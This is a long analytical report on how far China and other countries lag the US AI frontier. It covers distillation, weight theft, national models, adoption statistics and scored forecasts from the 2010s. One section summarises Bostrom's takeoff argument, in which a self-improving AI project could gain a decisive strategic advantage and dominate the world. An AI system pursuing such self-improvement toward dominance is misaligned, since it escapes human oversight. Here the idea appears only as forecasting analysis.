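Epoch AI estimated in April how much compute distillation saves. On a set of mathematics problems, the small models distilled from R1 did as well as models with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, but on GPQA Diamond they matched models with only several times more. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its recipe. Distillation may not require very large collections of answers, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could contain almost that many tokens on Lambert's own assumption, although he dismisses them as negligible.

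By the formula that converts compute into time, distillation would shorten the lag by five to six and a half months if it cut the compute a follower needs by two-thirds, and by about two months if it cut it by one-third. The lower figure is probably closer, because Epoch AI's examples are mostly of small models that learned from much larger ones, which is easier than building a model close to the teacher's level. American companies also distil their own unreleased models, so part of the saving benefits both sides.

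Those with the strongest opinions about distillation have something at stake. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, which it says distillation undermines. Beren works at Zyphra, an American company that itself distils other models, and Lambert builds open models with synthetic data. Events are a better test than these opinions, but so far they are ambiguous. Stronger American defences against distillation reportedly contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which suggests that distillation matters. But Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after those defences were in place, and it was about as close to the frontier as Kimi K3 had been.

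American companies can make distillation harder but probably cannot stop it. They can hide the model's reasoning, as Google did with Gemini, verify customers more strictly and share information about suspicious accounts. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. Each of these measures risks harming legitimate customers. A company could also sell its best model only to selected customers, but it would lose a lot of revenue. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in this way, and Chinese models still seem to have matched it after about the usual lag. This suggests that Chinese developers don't need access to one particular model to keep up, though by then they could have learned from other strong American models.

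### Theft of secrets and weights

Stealing a frontier model means copying its weights, which Toner says take up several terabytes. Five terabytes would take about 11 hours to send at one gigabit per second, but about 46 days if the company limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second. The obvious defences are to limit traffic in this way and to tighten control over who can access the weights. Toner cites a 2024 analysis by the research organisation RAND that found many security improvements the leading companies could make immediately.

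No public evidence shows that a Chinese laboratory has stolen the weights of a frontier American model. If one had stolen a model and released it, China's lag would have fallen almost to zero immediately, and Epoch AI's record through 2025 shows no such drop. A laboratory or government could still have stolen a model and kept it for its own use, which no benchmark would reveal.

Thefts of other secrets have been confirmed. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. The US Justice Department had accused him of sharing secrets with two Chinese companies.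 In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. It is not known whether any of this material helped a Chinese laboratory train a model.

### Ranking the channels by evidence

The evidence that publication spreads know-how is the strongest. Cottier's case studies link particular disclosures to particular models and estimate the time saved, and laboratories have repeatedly reproduced methods that their inventors described only in part. The evidence for open weights is the next strongest, since anyone can verify that developers build on them. However, open weights alone cannot bring a follower closer to the frontier than the best open model.

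Distillation comes third. The evidence that it happens on a large scale is strong, though most of it comes from the accusers. Estimates of its effect on the lag are little better than guesses. Distillation could still matter more than open weights for the gap between China and the United States, because it draws on the frontier models themselves. The movement of researchers comes fourth. There are many known examples, but no one has measured their effect. Theft comes last. Courts and companies have confirmed that people steal AI secrets, but no one has traced a follower's model to stolen secrets or weights.

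## Other countries: building models and using them

People in well over a hundred countries use AI chatbots, but few countries besides the United States and China build models anywhere near the frontier.

### Seven countries in the top 200

In November 2025, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* compared each country's best model with GPT-5, then the frontier. Only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Waters, 2026) lists how far behind each one was. The last column below counts back from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

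| Country | Months behind | Equivalent date at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | August 2025 |
| China | 5.3 | February 2025 |
| South Korea | 5.9 | February 2025 |
| France | 7.0 | January 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 | December 2024 |
| Canada | 7.8 | December 2024 |
| Israel | 11.6 | August 2024 |

According to CTech, the Chinese model was DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, which came out more than six weeks after GPT-5, so these lags are not differences between release dates. Microsoft must have converted a difference in performance into time, which makes its figures closest to a backward lag. The Israeli model was Jamba Large 1.7, from AI21 Labs. If the last column is right, it was about as good as the best American model from just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

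A place in the top 200 is weak evidence of frontier capability. Seven countries shared the 200 places, an average of almost 29 models each, so most models on the list were well below the best from their own country. Of the 324 open-weight models tracked in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the pseudonymous yaroslavvb, only 23 beat every earlier open model. A country can therefore enter the list with a model that would have been unremarkable a year earlier.

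The lags for the smaller countries also look short given their computing power. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. For a country with 1 percent, the compute ratio R is 72, and the formula that converts compute into time gives a lag of ln 72 / ln 9.9 ≈ 1.9 years, or about 22 months. The formula overestimates China's lag too, but by far too little to explain the difference between 22 months and seven. Probably these countries gain even more than China from published methods and open weights, and Microsoft's measure also misses skills in which they are further behind.

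The United Kingdom's result depends on how analysts assign nationality to models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but analysts usually count its Gemini models as American because Google owns the lab. If they counted Gemini as British, the United Kingdom would be much closer to the frontier.

Of the smaller countries, only France is easy to compare at an earlier date. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, scores 118.0 on the ECI in Epoch AI's table. That is level with the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo OpenAI released a month earlier, but 8 points below GPT-4, which was then almost nine months old. So France's backward lag was about nine months in 2023, compared with Microsoft's figure of seven months for 2025. The two figures come from different scales, so they don't show that France gained ground, but they suggest it has neither caught up nor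 fallen far behind.

### National models and borrowed weights

Several governments now support national models, but a model may not count as national if its developer starts from another country's weights. South Korea's science ministry made the origin of the weights a formal test. In 2025 it chose five teams to build a "sovereign" model, and in January 2026 it dropped two, including Naver Cloud, whose model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. LG's K-EXAONE, with 236 billion parameters, got the highest marks.

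Developers in the United Arab Emirates and India first built on foreign models and then trained their own. In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. K2 Think V2, which followed in January 2026, uses the university's own base model. The Indian company Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M on a Mistral model in 2025, then trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from scratch and presented them in February 2026.

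In Japan, Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which has about 700 billion parameters, in March 2026. Its published configuration file lists DeepSeek-V3's architecture, and observers concluded that Rakuten had trained the Chinese model further in Japanese. By contrast, Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 from scratch. That model has 675 billion parameters and was released in December 2025.

Building on foreign weights makes a country's lag hard to interpret. By yaroslavvb's count, the original DeepSeek-V3 was level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months older. A developer that builds on DeepSeek-V3 in 2026 therefore starts at the American frontier of March 2024 and has to make up two years through further training. The finished model's score would reflect DeepSeek's work as much as the developer's, and is weak evidence of whether the country could train a comparable model if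 the supply of foreign weights stopped.

The world's best open-weight model at the end of 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On 3 December, Raschka put it three months behind the frontier, so any open model from South Korea, France, the Emirates, Japan or India was at least three months behind by the same measure. The true lags are probably much longer, because even the best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

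A national model can be worth building even if it doesn't reach the frontier. It may handle the local language or law better than a foreign one, and the engineers who train it learn skills that raise the country's absorptive capacity.

### Where people use AI

Microsoft estimated that 64.0 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI at the end of 2025, compared with 60.9 percent in Singapore and 28.3 percent in the United States, which ranked 24th. The table adds later quarters, using Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and press summaries of the next report.

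| Percentage of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | End of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Global North | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
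| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

The summaries give different figures for generative AI use in the Emirates. IT之家 repeats the first-quarter figure of 70.1 percent, while the Emirati newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) and the Thai news site RYT9 both give 73.3 percent.

The United States trails South Korea in AI use by three to six months, though it led slightly a year earlier. South Korea passed 33 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, and the United States reached that level in the second quarter of 2026. The United States is still well ahead of China, where Microsoft estimated use at 15.4 percent in 2025.

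The gap between the Global North and South, which Microsoft describes as widening, grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But the two shares grew at almost the same rate, with the North's 1.75 times the South's at the start and 1.78 times at the end. The South gained about 3 points in that year and still needs almost 7 more to reach the North's level of early 2025. At that pace it will get there in the second half of 2028, about three years after the North.

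### How far to trust the figures

Microsoft's adjusted estimates start from activity on more than a billion Windows devices. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a survey, found that 60.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026, 1.8 times Microsoft's US figure for the second quarter. The slight differences in ages and dates can't explain that gap. The survey counts any use that people report, including occasional use on a phone, which Windows data would miss.

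The same correction can't apply everywhere, because it would put use in the Emirates at 135 percent. If the survey is right, Microsoft undercounts American users by a larger factor than Emirati users, and the Emirates' share of users is at most 1.6 times the American share, rather than 2.2 times. America's 21st place could be partly due to measurement error.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang*, which covers only ChatGPT, names Singapore and the Netherlands as leaders in the share of people who use it. Microsoft's data also show Singapore as a leader. The United States and India have the most ChatGPT users in total. Vietnam and Pakistan are among the top users of agentic tools, so heavy use of the newest features isn't confined to rich countries.

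OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a narrowing gap, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rising the most in its ranking in the second quarter of 2026. This ranking doesn't contradict Microsoft's figures, which are better evidence on the number of users, because it compares messages per person rather than the share of people who use AI. A country can also climb the ranking while falling further behind the top countries. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) explains that the ranking leaves out company accounts, the coding tool Codex and countries where OpenAI doesn't operate.

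Neither measure shows how much work people do with AI. In the Harvard survey, 40.5 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for work, but it accounted for only 5.3 percent of all working hours and saved 2.1 percent of them. Comin and Mestieri argue that intensity of use explains the divergence of incomes in the twentieth century. For generative AI, that intensity is still low even in a country where most adults have adopted it.

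### Income, internet access and language

Use falls off sharply where GDP per person is below $20,000, Microsoft found. Part of the reason is the kind of work people do. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated each country's exposure to AI from its mix of jobs:

n = Σ cⱼeⱼ / Σ cⱼ

Here cⱼ is the number of people in occupation j, and eⱼ is an estimate of how much of that occupation's work AI could speed up. Exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a large financial sector. Office and knowledge work makes up 61 percent of jobs in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique.

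The share of office work alone explains 91 percent of the variation in exposure, and income alone explains 77 percent. Together they explain 93 percent, so income adds little once the mix of jobs is known. Exposure predicts use. Where exposure is 0.10 higher, the share of people using AI is on average 19 percentage points higher in Microsoft's data, and use of Claude per working-age person is on average 12 times as high in Anthropic's. These are correlations, and countries with many office workers also tend to have better schools and faster internet. Murugan and colleagues assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, but a shop assistant in Lagos may do different work from one in Oslo.

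The effect of internet access is easier to separate. Microsoft estimated that 90.1 percent of people in the Global North and 65.7 percent in the South had internet access in the first quarter of 2026. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share online gives 30.5 percent for the North and 23.4 percent for the South. This reduces the North's lead from 1.79 times to 1.30 times, so access accounts for a little over half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Adding basic digital skills, which 70.1 percent of people have in the North and 48.2 percent in the South, reduces the lead to 1.23 times. However, the calculation is partly circular because Microsoft already uses internet access to adjust its estimates of AI use.

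Language also affects how many people use AI. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text for training models, have fewer users than their income and internet access would suggest. Use can grow quickly after models improve in a country's language, as it did in South Korea. On the reading section of a Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The number of Korean users grew by more than 80 percent from October 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with 35 percent worldwide. In Japan, the gap between English and Japanese scores on a broad knowledge test shrank from 20 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9 with GPT-4o, and use later rose quickly.

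The timing fits, but the Korean government was also promoting AI in schools and offices at the time, and in April 2025 a craze for turning photographs into cartoons in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli brought in millions of new users. Language can't explain America's position, since models work best in English. Attitudes may explain some of it. A survey that Microsoft cites found that 67 percent of people in the Emirates trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

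### Does the advantage go to the builder or the user?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads its use furthest through its economy. Many other accounts of how technology changes the balance of power hold that a country rises by dominating new industries early and collecting the profits. Ding argues that this view misunderstands general-purpose technologies, because their effect on productivity comes decades after the invention and from a wide range of industries.

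Ding tests the argument on three industrial revolutions. Britain's rise in the first, in Ding's account, owed more to the spread of machinery than to the cotton industry alone. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, the most celebrated science-based industry of the time, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics. Many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs, but computers spread faster through the American economy.

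The mechanism is what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers and agree on common standards. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and later many programmers, who could adapt a general technology to a particular factory or office. A few excellent laboratories cannot replace these engineers and programmers. For AI, this implies that a seven-month lag in building models matters much less than whether hospitals, factories and small firms can use a good one.

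Ding reasonably chose three cases to examine the mechanism closely, but they can't rule out other explanations. The countries differed in population, resources and finance as well as in engineering education, and Japan's growth also slowed because property and share prices collapsed and its workforce aged.

A stronger objection is that the outcome may be decided before AI has had decades to spread through the economy. AI already helps with AI research, whereas a better steam engine did little to speed up the design of the next one. If that help becomes large, the lead of the countries building AI could widen before firms elsewhere have reorganised to use it. Those countries also gain military and intelligence capabilities that don't depend on how widely businesses use AI.

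Using a model can also depend on the builder's permission. A factory that bought an American machine tool in 1900 kept it regardless of later US policy, but a firm that relies on a closed model loses it when the provider or a government ends the service. Ding's argument is most convincing for economic growth over decades in countries with secure access to good models. It is weaker for short contests between rival states and for countries whose suppliers can cut them off.

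### When a government withholds a model

Access lag is the delay between a model's release to customers in its home country and its release abroad. It is usually zero, but a government can create one suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

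Export controls on a service sold over the internet can cut off American customers too, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that can't check every customer's nationality may therefore have to stop serving everyone. Foreign customers then fall no further behind ordinary American ones, but both groups fall behind those who keep access, such as the developer's own staff and perhaps government agencies. A lag between countries appears if the government lets the company serve approved domestic customers first.

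The June interruption lasted 19 days. At a pace of 14 ECI points a year, the frontier gains about 0.7 points in that time. How much a customer lost depended more on which other models were available. One of the two models was presumably Claude Fable 5, which had come out three days before the order and scores 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about 158, was still on sale. Without any American model, the customer would have had to use Kimi K2.6, which scores more than 8 points below Fable 5. Withholding one company's model for three weeks therefore does little harm abroad, but a lasting restriction on all American companies would set foreign users back by several months.

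The episode may have mattered more as a warning. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A foreign hospital or bank that builds its work around a closed American model now has to consider that it could lose access with little notice.

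### What open weights change

Open weights limit the access lag. A country that loses access to every closed model can still use the best open one, so its users can't be much further behind than that model is. By yaroslavvb's count, this limit fell from 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in mid-2026. It would be longer if measured on private tests or the ECI.

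Countries with poor access to American services already rely on this alternative. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market in 2025 at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Its share was minimal in Israel and South Korea, where people can easily use other services. The exact shares are doubtful because Microsoft's Windows data may miss Chinese phone apps, but the pattern is clear. Use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Most users in these places use DeepSeek's free chatbot, which the company could withdraw, rather than running the weights on their own machines.

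Running the best open models independently takes a lot of memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, which is more than seven Nvidia B200 chips can hold. A university or ministry can afford that hardware, but most households and small firms would have to use smaller models. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. If a country were cut off from closed models, the lag would therefore be a few months for organisations with their own servers and up to a year for everyone else.

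The protection lasts only while somebody keeps publishing strong models, and in 2026 the publishers are mostly a few Chinese companies. If they stopped, a country that relied on their models would fall another month behind each month, unless it could train better models itself.

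## What was expected in the 2010s and how it turned out

Few of the best-known forecasts of the 2010s predicted that Western laboratories would hold the AI frontier alone. Some writers feared that a single project, in any country, would get far ahead of all the others. Others doubted that China could produce original technology, though few questioned its ability to copy. Eric Schmidt, who chaired Google's parent company, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee expected China to catch up or take the lead, and the Chinese government set target dates for doing so.

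### The fear that one project would pull away

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a modest lead could turn into a monopoly if AI began to improve itself quickly enough. He wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = D/R.

I is the system's intelligence, D is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so D rises with I. If D is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

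The outcome depends on how long this "takeoff" lasts compared with the lag between projects. If a takeoff lasts hours or days and the runner-up is months behind, the first project finishes before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far ahead. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the takeoff lasted months or years. The winner of a fast takeoff would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, he also thought exponential growth after the crossover might give the leader this advantage even without a fast takeoff.

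The faster productivity grows, the larger the gap that a given lag creates. If two projects' productivity doubles every d months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as productive. With a six-month lag, the ratio is 1.4 if productivity doubles every year, 64 if it doubles every month, and about 67 million if it doubles every week.

Bostrom's readers soon raised objections in a LessWrong forum discussion of the chapter, which KatjaGrace (2014) opened in October 2014 with *Superintelligence 7*. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output ($10 trillion, or about an eighth of the world economy at the time). He accepted that a very fast change could give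 one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Another participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first atomic bombs. A critic answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The United States had the only atomic bombs for 49 months without gaining control of the world, so a long lead in a powerful technology doesn't guarantee a monopoly of power.

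In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu regularly published their work, and that staff and interns carried ideas between laboratories. He did not assume that the leader would keep its methods to itself, and he expected openness about code and science to tighten the race and make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits. His argument therefore predicts a monopoly only under certain conditions, and he did not specify which country would have it.

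OpenAI's founders worried about Google in particular. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping the development of AI was almost certainly impossible, so he would prefer that somebody besides Google develop it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which draws on Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own publications. Google owned DeepMind, and Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two to three years. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk feared that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, could create a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Futurism quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, shares that fear.

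The emails also contain forecasts about how AI would spread. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and it did. A month later he wrote that AI lacked key ideas and that large computing clusters, though well worth having, "play a less important role". If ideas had remained the main obstacle, followers could have caught up by reading papers. According to OpenAI, by July 2017 he expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially but thought that less than $10 billion of it might be enough for AGI. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

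### Doubts about Chinese innovation

In the early 2010s, many Western writers thought China's political system would prevent it from inventing much. Wadhwa (2013), in *Chinese Can Innovate–But China Can’t*, acknowledged that the country produced more than a million engineering graduates a year, seven times as many as America, and had laboratories as good as any in the world. He thought the obstacle was the system rather than the people. The Diplomat's *Why China Can’t Innovate* (2014) likewise argued that President Xi Jinping praised innovation while the system discouraged it in practice.

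Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan examined the question in *Can China Lead?: Reaching the Limits of Power and Growth* (2014). An admiring review, *Can China Lead in Innovation?* (2014), found the book's conclusions "somewhat impressionistic". According to Brookings' *The Ties that Bind*, a Harvard Business Review article predicted that Chinese innovation would wane because Beijing controlled the universities too tightly. The Brookings commentary added that party members held 30 to 40 percent of the board seats in engineering societies and sometimes cut off discussion of impractical ideas. But it called it hard to predict whether China's autocratic form of capitalism would help or hinder the adoption of new technology.

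*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) compared countries using an AI Potential Index, which averaged each country's share of the world total in computing hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in data, which would have needed more than four times the weight of each other factor for the two scores to be equal.

Ding thought Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms developed anywhere but still lacked fundamental innovation. China had about 39,000 AI researchers, half as many as the United States, and only a quarter of them had more than ten years' experience. Hardware was China's biggest weakness. It produced less than 13 percent of the integrated circuits it used, and none of its top ten chip companies specialised in graphics processors, the best chips for training AI. Ding concluded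 that catching up in hardware might take a long time, "if it happens at all".

### Forecasts that China would catch up

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its plan for AI in July 2017. Schmidt summarised it at a conference that November, and journalists often presented his summary as a forecast of his own. Military Times (2017) reported that he was "describing the plan", although he also thought China was on track to fulfil it. His summary, as quoted in Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), went well beyond the text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

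| Year | The State Council's target | Schmidt's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and application in step with advanced levels worldwide | "They will have caught up" |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | "They will be better than us" |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels, with China the primary centre of AI innovation | "They will dominate the industries" |

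In the same interview, Schmidt forecast that the American lead would continue for five years and that China would then "catch up extremely quickly". Others exaggerated the plan too. Washington Examiner's *Google* reported that China aimed to overtake the United States as soon as 2020, but the plan aimed only to draw level by then. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) supported Schmidt's warning but described the plan as a promise to lead the world by 2025. It also reported that some people in the military and Silicon Valley had scoffed at China's ambitions, so American opinion was divided.

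Lee, a former president of Google China, expected China to win by applying AI better. *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018) reports that his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) predicted a slight Chinese lead within five years. He put the United States at least ten years ahead in fundamental research but thought this hardly mattered, because academics published openly and innovations travelled between Silicon Valley and Beijing in hours. He also expected China's AI systems to improve with data from its mobile internet users, who were three times as numerous as America's. He thought America could regain the lead only through another breakthrough like deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and put the odds of an American company making one at less than 10 percent.

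### Which Chinese targets were met

China seems to have met its 2020 and 2025 targets for the size of its AI industry. The plan called for a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. According to official Chinese figures, the industry was worth about 578 billion yuan in 2023, already above the 2025 target. It probably met the 2020 target too, since otherwise it would have needed to grow by an average of at least 57 percent a year to reach its 2023 size.

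These targets are weak evidence of technical progress. Ding compared the 2020 target with a research company's estimate for 2017 and found that meeting the target would require tenfold growth in three years. After that, growth of 20 to 22 percent a year would be enough to reach the 2025 and 2030 targets. Ding also noted that the line between core and related industries was unclear, so officials could meet a target partly by counting more companies.

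China missed the technical target for 2020 in language models. OpenAI published GPT-3 that May, and China didn't match it until 2021 at the earliest. China did better in speech and image recognition, where the plan already described it as a world leader in 2017. Because the target was for "overall technology", an assessor's verdict can depend on which of these fields they choose. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) introduces a follow-up plan from the industry ministry with more concrete metrics for 2020, but that plan covered products such as connected cars and service robots rather than the research frontier.

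The 2025 target was easier to meet because it required only "some technologies and applications" to lead the world. The strongest open-weight models of 2025 were Chinese, which could alone satisfy that requirement. China had also issued binding rules for generative AI by 2023, in line with its target of having initial AI laws by 2025. Whether it made "major breakthroughs in basic theories" is a matter of judgement. The plan's 2030 target, the only one of the three that requires China to lead overall, is still open.

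The plan correctly listed high-end chips, core algorithms and original theory among China's weaknesses, much as Ding did a year later. Chinese laboratories have since made important contributions to algorithms, but the chip gap remains large.

The government was less successful at picking companies. According to a Belfer Center paper, Xi designated Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime as national champions. The Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in 2025 and 2026 were built by Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and only Alibaba was among the five champions. Lee made a similar mistake when he named seven companies, four American and three Chinese, that he thought could make the next great breakthrough. He left out OpenAI, which released GPT-3 less than two years later.

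### Forecasts after the chip controls and ChatGPT

By 2023, forecasters could judge actual language models rather than numbers of engineers or phone users. In June that year, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs that Americans overestimated Chinese AI. Chinese researchers they had spoken with thought their country's models were at least two or three years behind. Toner, Xiao and Ding added that China's reliance on foreign research could make it hard for its companies to take the lead.

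A two-year lag roughly matched the recent past, since the Chinese model that most clearly surpassed GPT-3 had come out 26 months after it. But it was too long as a forecast, because a Chinese model passed GPT-4 only 11 months after the essay appeared. The essay was right that China would follow rather than lead. So far, the October 2022 chip controls haven't produced a lag of several years.

In a leaked memo that SemiAnalysis published in May 2023, a Google engineer made almost the opposite mistake. The engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage because open models were closing the gap very quickly. Open models kept following within months, but the best closed models stayed ahead. Cottier correctly forecast in 2022 that leading developers would publish less, yet the lag got shorter. Forecasters of that period were better at predicting what companies and governments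 would do than how much those actions would affect the lag.

### How the forecasts scored

The United States stayed ahead, but no company or country kept a given capability to itself for long. The lead passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and China usually followed within a year. In May 2026, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* still put the United States ahead in frontier models and in the deployment of advanced computing power. The table gives each forecast separate scores for the frontier, the speed of following and use.

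| Forecast | Who sets the frontier | How soon others follow | Who leads in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014: a fast takeoff gives one project control | Untested | Untested | No claim |
| OpenAI's founders, 2015–2016: DeepMind might pull away | Has not happened | No claim | No claim |
| Harvard Business Review article: state control of universities limits innovation | Right so far | No claim | No claim |
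| Schmidt, 2017: five more years of American lead, then rapid catch-up | Right until 2022 | Partly right, since the lag shrank but didn't close | No clear claim |
| State Council, 2017: targets for 2020 and 2025 | Missed for language models in 2020, arguably met for "some technologies" in 2025 | No separate claim | Industry-size targets apparently met |
| Ding, 2018: fast copying, little fundamental innovation, slow progress in chips | Right | Right | No clear claim |
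| Lee, 2018: slight Chinese lead within five years | Wrong | Right in direction, but months rather than hours | Probably wrong for chatbots, unclear for industry |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023: China at least two or three years behind | Right | Too long | No claim |

Ding's forecasts were the most accurate, largely because he distinguished copying algorithms from making chips. Laboratories need computing power to use the research they read, so research spreads less easily than Lee assumed.

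Lee also overestimated the importance of data. Records of mobile payments and shared rides help a company improve those services, but developers of language models needed huge amounts of text, and anyone could collect much of it cheaply from the internet. Ding's index had already shown how heavily a forecast of Chinese leadership depended on data.

The Harvard Business Review article may have been right that China would lag at the frontier, but for the wrong reason. DeepSeek's founder studied entirely in China, and his company was among the first to match OpenAI's reasoning models. Party control of universities may still have prevented some breakthroughs. But a shortage of computing power, which relaxing that control would not fix, explains more of the remaining lag than a lack of inventive engineers does.

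Lee's forecast about use is hard to judge because he meant "implementation" broadly. He told the journalist Fareed Zakaria, in an interview transcribed in *Kai-Fu Lee* (2018), that the United States would stay ahead in research and China would lead in implementation. Microsoft's figures show chatbot use in China well below the American level in 2025, although they may not count many Chinese phone apps. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes Chinese models as widely deployed in the country's businesses, government services and consumer devices. But Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, points to China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a skills shortage.

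Doubts about China's political economy have shifted from its ability to invent to the wider economy. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) accept that DeepSeek caused a sensation but argue that weak demand, overcapacity and deflation will stop China from leading. Benchmarks can't test that claim, and testing it will probably take years of productivity figures.

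### Vague wording and hindsight

Accounts of Lee's forecast in autumn 2018 differ widely on the date. Xing reported a slight Chinese lead in five years, or by 2023. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reported that China could move ahead in as little as two years, or by 2020. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, wrote that China would overtake the United States within a decade, or by 2028. The first two dates have passed without a Chinese lead at the frontier, but a defender of Lee could still choose the third or say that he meant business applications.

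Lee's estimate of less than 10 percent for another American breakthrough has a similar problem, because it is unclear whether large language models count. They were a breakthrough by most standards, and American companies built the leading ones, but they are a form of deep learning. If they count, the event Lee thought unlikely occurred, which would favour a rival forecaster who had said 50 percent over Lee by a factor of at least five. If they don't count, the estimate still looks reasonable, but Lee was wrong to claim that only such a breakthrough could keep America ahead.

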